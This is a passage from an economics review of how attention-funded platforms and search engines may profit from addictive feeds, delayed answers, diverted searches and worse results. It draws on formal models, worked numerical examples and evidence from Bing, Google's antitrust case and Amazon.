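In their model, platforms sell targeted ads to an established seller and to a newcomer that shoppers can discover only through advertising. The newcomer needs just one ad to reach a shopper, so the established seller can keep it out only by buying the ad slot on every platform the shopper uses. Suppose a shopper uses three platforms, and the newcomer would earn $2 from reaching this shopper while the established seller would lose $5. Keeping the newcomer out would require paying each platform $2, or $6 in total, which is more than the established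 seller would lose. If two of the platforms merge and sell a single slot, the cost falls to $4 and the established seller pays it. The shopper then never hears about the newcomer, and the platforms' combined revenue rises from $1 to $4.

Data on advertising in search results fit this motive. According to research that Prat and Valletti cite, well-known brands get only 1–4% more clicks by advertising on searches for their own names, but would lose 18–42% of their clicks if a competitor took the ad slot.

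The effect of a merger depends on how many platforms each person uses. If half of users are only on one platform and half are only on the other, merging the two does not change the number of ways to reach each person. If everyone divides their time equally between both, the merger halves that number. The platforms have the same market shares in either case, so a regulator who looked only at total use could not tell the two cases apart. Prat and Valletti take people's use of each platform as given, so their model cannot be used to weigh the loss of ways to reach people against any reduction in addictiveness.

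### Users who do not foresee the harm

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users know how addictive a platform is before joining and stay away if it would do them more harm than good. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025) and *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) present two versions of a model that drops this assumption. An established platform competes with a weaker rival, and each chooses how much of its feed to fill with harmful content, meaning content that keeps people on the platform longer but makes them worse off. Some users take the harm into account when they choose a platform, while "naive" users ignore it.

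If few users foresee the harm, the established platform fills its feed with harmful content and keeps only the naive users. Those who foresee the harm join the rival. But they have nowhere better to go, so the rival adds harmful content until they gain nothing from using it. If many users foresee the harm, the established platform limits harmful content enough to keep them, and the naive users benefit too. If the share is in between, the platforms vary their choices unpredictably.

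Banchio and colleagues prove that users as a group do better when everyone joins the established platform than when some join the rival. When people leave a dominant platform, it no longer has to limit harmful content to keep them, which can make things worse for those who stay.

The numerical example in the 2026 version shows how suddenly this can happen. The established platform is worth 10 to a user if its feed contains no harmful content and −4 if the feed is entirely harmful. One user in ten foresees the harm. The established platform's harmless content has a quality of 3, and the rival's is lower. If the rival's quality is 0.5, everyone uses the established platform and gets a value of 1.25. Raising the rival's quality to 0.59 makes it a stronger threat, so the established platform cuts harmful content a little and everyone gets 1.35. At 0.7, keeping the users who foresee the harm is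 no longer worthwhile for the established platform. The model's equations imply that it then chooses an entirely harmful feed about 84% of the time, and the average user gets about −2.9.

The effect of having a rival at all depends on how many people foresee the harm. If the rival's quality is 0.7, the average user's benefit is:

| Share of users who foresee the harm | Established platform alone | With the rival |
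|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| 10% | 0 | −2.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 1.5 |

A platform without a rival limits harmful content just enough to keep everyone when 10% of users foresee the harm. With a rival, it would have to offer those users more to keep them, so it gives up on them instead. When 20% of users foresee the harm, they are too valuable to lose, so the platform keeps them even if it has a rival.

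These results suggest that measures to help smaller platforms would work better alongside measures to make users more aware of harm. Banchio and colleagues find that both platforms can end up showing no harmful content if they are equally good and enough users foresee the harm. But greater awareness alone can give the established platform the whole market.

The model's predictions depend heavily on the share of users who foresee the harm, which nobody has measured in the form the model requires. Banchio and colleagues cite evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems, but those users are not necessarily naive. A person who avoids an app because they expect to scroll for too long has a self-control problem and is also the kind of user Ichihashi and Kim describe. Banchio and colleagues also cite research in which people expected to feel better after using Facebook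 but felt worse, which is more direct evidence of poor foresight.

Users' foresight matters most when addictive features are cheap to add. If the features cost nothing in Ichihashi and Kim's model, only the risk of losing users who foresee the harm limits them. Without that risk, two platforms could both raise d to 2, and a user with two hours would end up with a payoff of about −3.6. If adding d costs d², the platforms stop at 0.25 whether or not users foresee the harm, because going further would cost more than it brings in. Many notifications and autoplay features are probably closer to costing nothing, at least for a firm that already has the software.

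We cannot tell from retention data how well users foresee a feature's effects on them. Instagram users with Reels were more likely to keep using the service, possibly because they valued the feature, and Ichihashi and Kim find that competition improves service quality when a feature makes a platform both more attractive to join and more rewarding to use. But naive users, who don't foresee harm, would also have stayed if Reels harmed them.

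## Why would a service delay a useful answer it could give at once?

A service that earns money from attention can profit from delaying an answer even if its users know exactly what it is doing and don't lack self-control. They will stay as long as the chance of getting the answer in the next minute is high enough to make that minute worth their time.

For the boiler owner, the answer is worth $2 and a minute of time is worth 20 cents. Suppose that each minute the service has a 10% chance of giving the answer and otherwise shows something irrelevant. Staying another minute takes 20 cents' worth of time and brings a 10% chance of something worth $2, so it is just worthwhile. If no answer comes, the owner faces the same choice again, because the minutes already spent are gone either way. The average wait is ten minutes, or $2 worth of time, so on average the owner gains nothing from the service.

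Knoepfle (2024), in *Dynamic Competition for Attention*, proves that a service without rivals can always take the whole value of its information in this way. Because people are free to leave, they never expect to do worse by staying than by going, but the service arranges the wait so that they never expect to do better. About 65% of boiler owners would be lucky and get their answer within ten minutes, while the other 35% would wait longer and wish they had never started.

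### More reliable answers and longer waits

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) studies a version of this problem in which people need time to absorb information. In its main example, a user must choose between two actions and at first has no idea which is right. The right choice gains 1, the wrong one loses 1, and each unit of time spent waiting takes away 2. If a unit of benefit is $10 and a unit of time is 100 minutes, this user's time is also worth $12 an hour.

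The platform shows nothing useful until an item arrives that recommends one of the actions and is right with probability p. The item is equally likely to arrive at any moment. A more reliable item removes more of the user's uncertainty, and the user can absorb only a certain amount of information per minute, so more reliable items have to be rarer. With the limit used in the example,

average wait = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln (1 − p)

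user's net benefit = (2p − 1) − 2 × average wait

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best item for the user is right about 73% of the time, takes 0.11 units of time to arrive and leaves a net benefit of 0.24. But the platform can hold the user's attention for longer with an item that is right about 92% of the time and takes 0.40 units. This leaves the user only 0.02, which is still slightly better than guessing, so the user waits for it.

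The table converts these figures into minutes and dollars and adds two more cases from the same formulas:

| What the platform offers | Chance of being right | Average wait | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best item for the user | 73.1% | 11 minutes | $2.40 |
| A rarer, more reliable item | 91.6% | 40 minutes | $0.23 |
| The item that holds attention longest | 92.4% | 42 minutes | $0 |
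| A certain answer | 100% | 69 minutes | −$3.86 |

Moving from the first row to the second gives the user $3.69 worth of extra reliability but takes $5.86 worth of extra time. The platform cannot go as far as the last row, because nobody would wait that long. It stops at 92.4%, where it gets almost four times as much attention as the user would choose to give.

Hébert and Zhong prove that the same thing happens with any number of actions and possible answers. One of the platform's best policies is always a "dilution", in which a few decisive items are scattered among material that changes nothing. The user ends up no better off than someone who decides without any information. This result doesn't depend on the limit on absorption. A certain answer that the user could take in immediately would be worth $10, and the platform would still make it arrive after 50 minutes on average.

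The user also ends up with more extreme beliefs, 92% sure instead of 73%. Hébert and Zhong compare this to the "rabbit holes" that people fall into on social media. The comparison is loose, because the items in the model don't mislead users. Users lose time, but those who are 92% sure are right 92% of the time. Hébert and Zhong also apply the same mathematics to a teacher whose students care only about passing a test. The teacher gets them to learn more than they would choose to, which few people would call a harm.

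### What the platform counts as engagement

In a revised version of the paper, Hébert and Zhong (2026) show that what people see depends on which kind of attention earns money. If all attention earns money, the platform's best policy is "narrow but deep". It provides only information relevant to the user's decision, but more of it than the user wants, as in the example above.

If the platform earns money only from attention to irrelevant material, such as ads people click on, its best policy is "broad but noisy". The user gets exactly the useful information they would have chosen, mixed with just enough advertising to use up the benefit. In the example, the item is right 73% of the time and the average visit lasts 23 minutes, of which about 12 go to advertising. The policy works only if people cannot easily tell the ads apart from the content they came for.

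If a platform switched from the first measure of engagement to the second, the average visit would fall from 42 minutes to 23, but the user's net benefit would be zero under both. Shorter visits are therefore weak evidence that a service has started to treat its users better.

Funding a service through attention is also wasteful. A platform that could charge money would offer the 11-minute item, which users value most, and could charge up to $2.40 for it. At 20 ads an hour and one cent an ad, the 42-minute visit brings in 14 cents. If the platform charged the full $2.40, the user would gain nothing in either case, but the platform would receive the benefit that the longer wait destroys. Hébert and Zhong acknowledge that free services attract far more users, which is a good reason for staying free that their model leaves out.

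### How to make people wait

The boiler service could also promise the answer after exactly ten minutes. In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) work out which schedule is best for a service. The best schedules all leave the user with no net benefit from the visit, so the choice among them depends on how the service's income grows during a visit.

If each extra minute brings in less than the one before, perhaps because advertisers pay less to reach the same person again, the service does best by giving the answer after a fixed wait. If later minutes bring in more, it does best with a constant chance of giving the answer at each moment, which produces some very long visits. Marketing researchers often find a mixture: ads have little effect until people have seen them several times, then work well, and eventually wear out. In that case, the best schedule starts with a constant chance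 and ends with a fixed wait.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare these schedules to ads that viewers cannot skip. Viewers learn nothing during each ad, and when it ends they get either the answer or another ad. They are willing to sit through the next ad, even though they might have been better off never starting.

Users have reason to doubt a fixed wait, however, because after ten minutes the service would gain by asking for ten more. A user who expects this won't start. A constant chance of getting the answer avoids the problem because the service faces the same situation every minute and never has a reason to change its policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a service can also make a fixed wait credible by giving out the information in instalments.

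In their example, a wrong decision lowers the user's utility by 1, and each period of waiting lowers it by 1/9. The user starts with a one-in-three chance of deciding wrongly. Partial information reduces this chance to 2/9 in the first period and 1/9 in the second, and the third period settles the question. Each reduction is worth 1/9 to the user, which exactly offsets the wait for it. The user keeps what they have learned, so after two periods the rest of the answer is worth only one more period of waiting, and the user would leave if the service delayed it further.

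A service can also lengthen some visits by making people less sure of the answer. Suppose the boiler owner is 80% confident that the left valve is the right one, and opening the wrong valve would cost $10. Knowing the answer is worth 20% of $10, or $2, which is enough to hold the owner's attention for ten minutes. If the service immediately confirms the left valve to three-quarters of the owners for whom it is correct, and tells everyone else nothing, 60% of all owners leave. The other 40% treat the silence as evidence against the left valve and now think the two equally likely. The answer is worth $5 to them, so they will wait 25 minutes on average.

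Owners still average ten minutes, so this schedule suits a service whose income rises faster the longer a visit lasts. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if a service can produce any given pattern of visit lengths by controlling information, it can also produce that pattern with a schedule under which people who are still waiting never become more certain.

### People who already have an opinion

*Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024) allows the user and the service to disagree about which answer is likely. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a food supplement works, while the service puts it at 40%. The service offers to tell the user soon if the supplement works. The user expects a quick answer with 80% probability, but the service sees only a 40% chance of losing their attention early, so it can keep them with the offer at a small expected loss of attention.

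Saeedi and colleagues call this "catering to the bias". The service delivers news that supports the user's existing belief before news that contradicts it. If the supplement doesn't work, this user waits longest to find out. The mathematics is the same if the service and the user agree on the odds but the user has a form of confirmation bias, caring more about hearing one answer than the other.

If the service is more impatient than the user, it may reveal nothing at first, then confirm the user's opinion if it is right, and reveal the opposite answer only at the end. If the user is more impatient, the service favours the user's opinion first only when the disagreement is large enough. In extreme cases, the user receives news about only one of the two answers during the visit.

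The relative patience of the user and the service matters even when they don't disagree. Suppose an answer doubles the value of a decision, and that value shrinks by about 10% for every minute of delay. The user would wait at most 6.9 minutes for an answer that comes at a fixed time, but up to ten minutes on average for one that could come at any moment, because the possible gain from a very early answer outweighs the possible loss from a very late one. A service that is impatient for income still prefers the fixed wait.

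Saeedi and colleagues compare services that delay answers to websites built mainly to show ads, which account for 21% of ad impressions on the web, according to the trade body IAB UK. Such a site might promise a list of 20 actors and put each one on a separate page, so a reader curious about number 17 has to click through 17 pages.

They also cite a field experiment in which Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from news outlets they disagreed with, even outlets they had subscribed to. This is consistent with catering to the bias, but also with a simpler algorithm that shows people whatever they are most likely to click on and isn't designed to control when they learn something.

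In this model, personalised feeds are not clearly worse than public news. A service that sends everyone the same news has to release it faster to keep people with different opinions interested, but some of them leave with an incomplete answer. Personalised news is slower but more complete. In simulations by Saeedi and colleagues, opinions can move apart under either system, and personalisation does not clearly make them move further apart.

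A flat percentage tax on advertising revenue takes the same share of what each minute earns, so it would not change any of these schedules unless it drove the service out of business.

### When the user keeps some of the benefit

These results require a service that can deliver a decisive item at any moment. Hébert and Zhong (2022) show that if information can only arrive gradually and there are two possible answers, the platform can do no better than to follow the policy that is best for the user. In the example, a user whose confidence rises smoothly has to pass 73% on the way to 92%. At 73%, further information is no longer worth the time, so the user stops and keeps the full $2.40. The platform can hold them longer only by making their confidence jump past 73%.

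With three or more possible answers, the platform's and user's interests can diverge again even if information arrives gradually, because the platform can draw the user into questions that don't help with the decision. Whether information arrives gradually or all at once depends on the subject. A user learns how a heating system works in many small steps, but learns the name of a valve all at once.

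Users also keep some value if the platform has few kinds of content to choose from. A platform with only the first two items in the table would pick the slower one and leave the user 23 cents.

Ignorance about users has a similar effect. Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform knows each person's preferences perfectly, which they describe as the aim of platforms with unlimited data. Suppose instead that some boiler owners value their time at $12 an hour and others at $6, and the service must offer everyone the same chance of an answer per minute. A 10% chance keeps both groups for an average of ten minutes, while a 5% chance keeps only the second group, for an average of 20. If most owners are in the first group, the service does better with 10%, and owners in the second group come out $1 ahead on average. With better data about individual users, the service could offer the second group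 a 5% chance and eliminate that gain.

A net benefit of zero is the worst result only for owners who judge their chances correctly. An owner who thinks the chance of an answer is 10% a minute when it is really 5% will spend an average of $4 worth of time on an answer worth $2, unless they notice and leave.

### Rivals, other sources and repeat visits

Knoepfle finds that competition helps users a great deal when services offer similar information. Each service can then get attention only for what its information adds to everyone else's. Suppose several sources each give a noisy estimate of some quantity, and together they would reduce the user's expected squared error by 80%, an improvement worth $8. If the sources divide the same total information equally, Knoepfle's formula gives:

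| Number of sources | Value of the time the user spends | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.00 | $0 |
| 2 | $2.67 | $5.33 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $6.00 |

These figures are for the best outcome for users, and Knoepfle does not rule out worse ones. If the number of independent sources grows without limit and each has its own information, the user learns the answer immediately.

This is the opposite of the result in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where competition between two platforms made both more addictive when attention was scarce. A person can enjoy two feeds in one evening, but once one service has named the right valve, they no longer need an answer from the other.

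The benefit disappears if people need to combine information from several services. If one site can identify the boiler and only another can explain the valves on that model, neither is any use alone, and each can require the full $2 worth of the owner's time. The owner would then have to spend $4 worth of time and might give up on both. Knoepfle's result excludes such cases by assuming that each source's information is worth more when its rivals have revealed less.

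Competition also helps in two models of persuasion, where senders care about what people conclude rather than how long they stay. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) finds that two competing senders provide as much information as the receiver would choose to acquire, if attention takes enough effort. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) finds that a single sender leaves the receiver no better off than a default guess would, while two senders with opposite aims can leave the receiver better off if they can send enough reports.

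A service can't delay an answer as long when the user has somewhere else to look, even if that source isn't a full competitor. If the boiler owner knows a manual would give them the answer in three minutes, at a cost of 60 cents, no service can hold them for longer than three minutes on average, so they keep at least $1.40 of the $2. This works only if the owner knows the manual exists and trusts it. If they would also have to check the service's answer against the manual, they would do better to open the manual first.

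Repeat visits protect users from delay less than one might expect. Hébert and Zhong model a single question, but a service without rivals could apply the same policy to every new one. Users would have no reason to stay away, though they would expect no net gain from each visit.

If there are rivals, a service that delays answers risks losing its users' later questions, and their value depends on how the service sells ads. A service that shows ads at a constant rate per minute earns as much from one ten-minute visit as from sixty ten-second visits, so it can lose many return visits without losing revenue if the remaining visits are long enough. A search engine that sells ads against each query may earn as much from a ten-second visit as from a long one, so it has much more to lose if a user takes later questions elsewhere.

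## Do search engines earn more when their results are worse?

A search engine can earn more for a while when its results get worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%.

People who didn't find what they wanted searched again with other words, and each new query gave Bing another page for ads. The ads also looked better beside bad results, because the bug had worsened only the unpaid links, which a search engine ranks by relevance. A boiler owner who sees ten useless links and one ad for a heating engineer is more likely to click the ad. This second effect was probably larger, because if queries rose by 10% and revenue by 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18%.

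Kohavi and colleagues compare the gain to what a shop earns by raising its prices: revenue rises at first, but customers gradually leave for competitors. The experiment measured only the immediate gain, so the later loss is an inference. Users could also leave too slowly for an experiment lasting a few weeks to detect. Suppose poor results raised revenue per user by 30% but drove away 2% of the remaining users every month. Monthly revenue would take 13 months to fall back to its starting level, and for more than two years the firm would have earned more in total than if its results had stayed good.

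### Which number should a search engine try to raise?

The bug was awkward for Microsoft because query share and revenue per search were two of its executives' main long-term goals for Bing. Query share is Bing's distinct queries in a month divided by those of all search engines, where an immediate repeat of the same query within half an hour doesn't count again. Kohavi and colleagues break Bing's own queries into three terms:

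monthly queries = users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. Suppose 100 million users each have ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 2 billion queries. If poor results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 2.2 billion. But if users then have only nine sessions a month, the total falls to 1.98 billion, slightly less than before.

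The first term, the number of users, can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many users go into each group. The third, queries per session, is ambiguous because fewer queries can mean that people found the answer sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues would like to minimise the number of queries people need for each task they complete, but it is hard to detect where one task ends and the next begins.

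That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its evaluation metric because satisfied people come back more often. Bing still wanted revenue to rise, as long as sessions per user did not fall.

By this measure, a change like the bug would look bad as soon as people began to stay away. But like retention, the measure can also rise because a wrong answer brought people back. Kohavi and colleagues also found that, for several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment for longer did not make the estimated effect more precise, so a slow loss of users could go unnoticed. They also had to assume that better results would attract new users, which this kind of experiment cannot measure.

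Some ways of making a search engine worse lose money immediately. Kohavi and colleagues cite research at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in which delays of a few hundred milliseconds seriously reduced revenue. A slow page delays the ads as well as the search results. The Bing bug raised revenue because it made the search results worse while leaving the ads that competed with them intact.

### What a loss of quality cost Google

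In 2020, Google studied how lower search quality affected its revenue, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's August 2024 opinion in *United States v. Google*. A one-point drop in Google's quality score, about twice the drop from removing Wikipedia from the results, was associated with a 0.66% to 0.99% fall in search revenue over about three months.

A lasting loss of that size would cost a firm with $100 billion of annual search revenue between $660 million and $990 million a year. That would pay for a lot of engineering, but users could lose several times as much.

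The study is therefore good evidence that better results add little to Google's revenue. Revenue still fell when results got worse, so the study is not evidence that Google gains from worse results alone. But Google could profit from a change that lowered quality by a point if the same change raised advertising revenue by, say, 2%.

A Google witness cautioned that the figures might not apply to larger losses of quality. People may put up with a slightly worse search engine but abandon a much worse one. Three months is also a short time to change a habit, so the effect of even a one-point loss could grow.

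Revenue rose in the Bing experiment and fell in Google's study, perhaps partly because they made results worse in different ways. Most queries show no commercial intent and so bring up no ads, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Wikipedia probably matters most for queries like these. Someone who looks up the height of a mountain and gets a poor page has no ad to click instead. The search engine earns nothing from the poor page, and it risks losing that person's later searches that would show ads, such as one for a hotel.

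The court treated Google's ability to lower quality while losing so little as a sign of monopoly power. On that reading, the reward for quality is weak partly because of Google's market position, and a search engine with stronger rivals would lose more by lowering quality. Google had 89.2% of general search queries in the United States and 94.9% on mobile devices. About half of US queries came through browsers and phones on which Google had paid to be the exclusive default, and another 20% came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves. The court found that people rarely change the default.

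Google paid $26.3 billion for these default placements in 2021, almost four times all its other search-related costs combined. Most of this was a transfer to companies such as Apple, so it wasn't wasted as rival firms' spending on signals can be. But it indicates how much a search engine will pay for queries that arrive by default.

Google told the appeals court that Apple and Mozilla made it their default because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Both accounts could be right, because a search engine might need to be good to win the contract but then run little risk of losing individual users.

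### Where the Google case stands

The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside search results. Its final judgment, entered on 5 December 2025, requires Google to give qualified competitors some of its user data and information about its search index, and to supply them with search results and text ads. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) also covers generative AI products if one of their main functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics. The court refused to make Google sell Chrome, to require screens on which users choose a search engine, or to ban all payments for default placement.

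Both sides have appealed. The US Department of Justice argues that the court should have asked whether competition could recover without a ban on payments before it considered the harm a ban might do to companies like Apple. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its brief on 21 October 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides had jointly asked for a date as early as 9 December.

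The appeal is unlikely to change what is known about quality and revenue. The government says Google disputes the legal conclusions but does not argue that the factual findings on its monopoly power are clearly wrong.

### Free results that compete with ads

Before they founded Google, Sergey Brin and Larry Page expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over the people who search. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), they described a major search engine that did not return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that query, which it might not have needed if the results had been better.

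Search engines have since learned that they can show the home page a user is looking for and still sell the ad. Searches for a particular website make up 12% of Google's queries, and Google earns money from ads on them. Research cited by Prat and Valletti suggests that companies buy ads on searches for their own sites partly to keep competitors out of the slot.

Alexander White, in *Search Engines* (2013), and Greg Taylor, in *Search Quality and Revenue Cannibalization by Competing Search Engines* (2013), both model a search engine whose unpaid results attract users but also take clicks away from its ads. Taylor shows that competing search engines can end up with poor results even if good ones cost nothing to provide.

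Suppose an ad click brings in 50 cents, and 20% of queries lead to an ad click when the unpaid results are poor, but only 12% when they are good. A query then earns 10 cents with poor results and 6 cents with good ones. A search engine with no rivals would provide good results only if poor ones reduced its queries by more than 40%.

Now suppose there are two search engines, each with 500 queries a day. If both have poor results, each earns $50. If one of them improves and attracts half of the other's queries, it has 750 queries at 6 cents and earns $45, so the improvement doesn't pay. It would have to attract more than two-thirds of its rival's queries to come out ahead. If both start with good results, each earns $30, and one that let its results get worse would gain as long as it lost less than 40% of its queries. The outcome depends on how readily people switch:

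| Share of a search engine's queries that move if its rival is better | Results that can last |
|---|---|
| Less than 40% | Poor results at both |
| 40% to 67% | Good results at both, or poor results at both |
| More than 67% | Good results at both |

In the middle row, two search engines both stay good or both stay poor, depending on how they started, although people are equally willing to switch in each case.

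Competition therefore helps only if people notice a difference in quality and act on it, which is a hard condition to meet when most of them use the default search engine. Brin and Page added that even experts find search engines hard to evaluate, so a small bias towards advertisers could go unnoticed. The conflict disappears for queries without ads, because a better free answer can't displace ad clicks there. For commercial queries, an AI summary that answers the question above the links could displace ad clicks as well as visits to websites.

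The court's findings suggest another reason why quality may be worth more to a search engine than the revenue from today's queries. Search engines learn which pages to show from what people type and click, so more users lead to better results, which attract more users. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, an amount that would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect. But a firm that gets its users through default placements can collect the same data without attracting them with better results.

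### Showing people something else first

A search engine or shopping site can also make people look at something else before giving them what they want. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, call this search diversion, which they define as getting people to search more than they would like. Supermarkets do something similar when they put milk at the back of the shop.

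The site gives up some visits in exchange for more revenue from each one. Suppose that finding the right seller is worth $3 to a shopper, and that looking at any seller takes time worth between nothing and $3, depending on the shopper. The site earns 10 cents when someone looks at the right seller. It can also send people to a wrong seller first, which pays a different amount. Shoppers know how often this happens, and those whose time is too valuable stay away. If the value of shoppers' time is spread evenly over the range, the results per potential shopper are:

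| Searches sent to a wrong seller first | Shoppers who use the site | Site's income if a wrong seller pays 30 cents | Site's income if a wrong seller pays 5 cents | Average benefit to shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 cents | 10 cents | $1.50 |
| Half | 67% | 17 cents | 8 cents | $1.00 |
| All | 50% | 20 cents | 7.5 cents | $0.75 |

In this model, the site profits from diversion only if it earns more from the wrong seller than from the right one. It is then willing to lose half its shoppers. Hagiu and Jullien, in *Designing a Two-Sided Platform*, find the same pattern in a more general model, where an intermediary is more likely to make search worse when it earns more from the less popular store. It may make search even worse if the search design also affects the prices stores charge.

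*Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) shows that an entry fee weakens the motive to send shoppers to the wrong seller first. If the site in the example charged each shopper 50 cents to enter, it would earn 50 cents per potential shopper by sending everyone straight to the right seller, but 37.5 cents by sending everyone to a wrong one first. For each shopper who stayed away, it would lose the fee as well as the 10 cents.

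Amazon's search results look like a case of diversion. For *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), Dash, Ghosh and colleagues ran 4,800 simulated searches on Amazon in four countries and collected about 2 million unpaid results and 638,000 sponsored ones. Some products ranked below 100th in the unpaid results but appeared as sponsored results above the first unpaid one. The top sponsored products usually cost more and were of poorer quality than the top unpaid ones.

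The simulated searches show what Amazon puts in front of shoppers, which is the first half of the argument. They can't measure how many people bought the worse product, or how many scrolled past it and lost only a few seconds. Amazon also takes a commission when outside sellers make a sale, so it has some reason to avoid ads that put people off buying.

### Users who learn to ignore ads

Bad ads can cost a search engine money even if nobody leaves, because people who have clicked on useless ads may stop looking at ads altogether. *The Pollution Effect* (2009) uses this idea to argue that search engines should penalise irrelevant ads much more heavily. Search engines choose which ads to show by combining how much the advertiser bids with how likely people are to click. A simple version of the rule is

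score = bid × (chance of a click)^α

where a higher α gives more weight to relevance. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 a click and gets clicks from 2% of searchers, while another bids $1 and gets clicks from 3.5%. With α = 1, which the major search engines used at the time, the first ad scores 0.04 and beats the second, which scores 0.035. With α = 2, the second wins by about 0.0012 to 0.0008. If advertisers pay what they bid, the search engine gives up half a cent each time it shows the second ad. It may earn that back if relevant ads keep people willing to look at the next one. *The Pollution Effect* suggests that a setting above 1 could benefit searchers, advertisers and the search engine together.

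Google researchers Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang later measured whether people do learn in this way, and describe the work in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). In one method, they showed two groups of users different ads for a period and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. People became more likely to click on ads after seeing relevant ones that led to good pages, and less likely to after seeing poor ones.

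This can make an initially profitable change lose money. If extra ads raise revenue by 10% at first but people gradually become 12% less likely to click, revenue ends up about 3% lower than before. Google used the findings to give ad quality more weight in its auctions and to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Hohnhold and colleagues expected the cut to increase revenue in the long run.

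This is the best evidence that a search engine can profit by treating its users better, and the firm that produced the evidence acted on it. But it concerns the quality of the ads, whereas the Bing bug made the unpaid results worse. If a search engine had good ads and poor unpaid results, users could learn to go to the ads first, which would raise the search engine's revenue for as long as they kept coming back.

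## Do people want the time that feeds get from them?

People appear to want to spend most, but not all, of the time they spend on feeds. Many limit their own use when they get a tool to do it, yet they ask for large payments to give up a platform for a month.

Economists usually treat what people do as evidence of what they want, an assumption known as revealed preference. By this assumption, someone who watches 14 videos when they could have stopped after 10 must have preferred the last four to anything else they could have done. The assumption fails when people do things they would have decided against in advance. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping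 someone would take it away.

### A platform that means well

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants.

If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how visits tend to turn out.

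Each item takes time worth W, and is worth v on average to the reflective self until that self has had enough. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". For a user who opens the app,

average number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

user's net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

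The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the items the user watches afterwards on impulse, which take time but have no value.

Suppose a 30-second video is worth 15 cents to a user, takes 10 cents' worth of time, and the user wants to watch ten of them on average. The formulas give:

| Moreishness (p) | Average videos per visit | User's net benefit per visit |
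|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 cents |
| 0.50 | 11 | 40 cents |
| 0.80 | 14 | 10 cents |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform's videos become more moreish, visits get steadily longer until the user suddenly stops coming. In the last row, a visit would leave the user almost 7 cents worse off, so the reflective self never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often a platform's heaviest users.

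Better videos also make visits longer. If they raised the average to 14 videos with no moreishness, the net benefit would be 70 cents. The user in the third row also watches 14 videos but gains only 10 cents. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell these cases apart.

Removing everything moreish can also leave users worse off, because content that is hard to stop watching is often more enjoyable. If the value of each video also rises by up to 4 cents as p goes from 0 towards 1, the user is best off at p = 0.5, watching 11 videos for a net benefit of 60 cents. But a platform that wants the longest possible visits raises p to about 0.9, where the user watches almost 19 videos for no net benefit.

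Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best content for users, it must be more moreish than the best content, or hold people's interest for longer while being worth less per item. The slow boiler video is an example of the second kind, and it wastes time even for someone with perfect self-control. Time spent is a good guide to what users want if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

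A platform that cared only about advertising revenue would make the same choices as the well-meaning one, so an unhealthy feed is not in itself evidence of bad intentions. But the model probably understates what a well-meaning platform can do. Real firms also know how often people return and how many leave, and they can ask users questions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people are more or less satisfied after longer visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

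A firm could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. If users wanted ten videos and watched 14, the implied moreishness is 0.8. Reducing unwanted use to zero would be a poor goal, however, because a person who never opens the app also has no unwanted use.

### Teaching a feed what to show

People can try to improve a feed by ignoring what they would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a person's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold the person longest.

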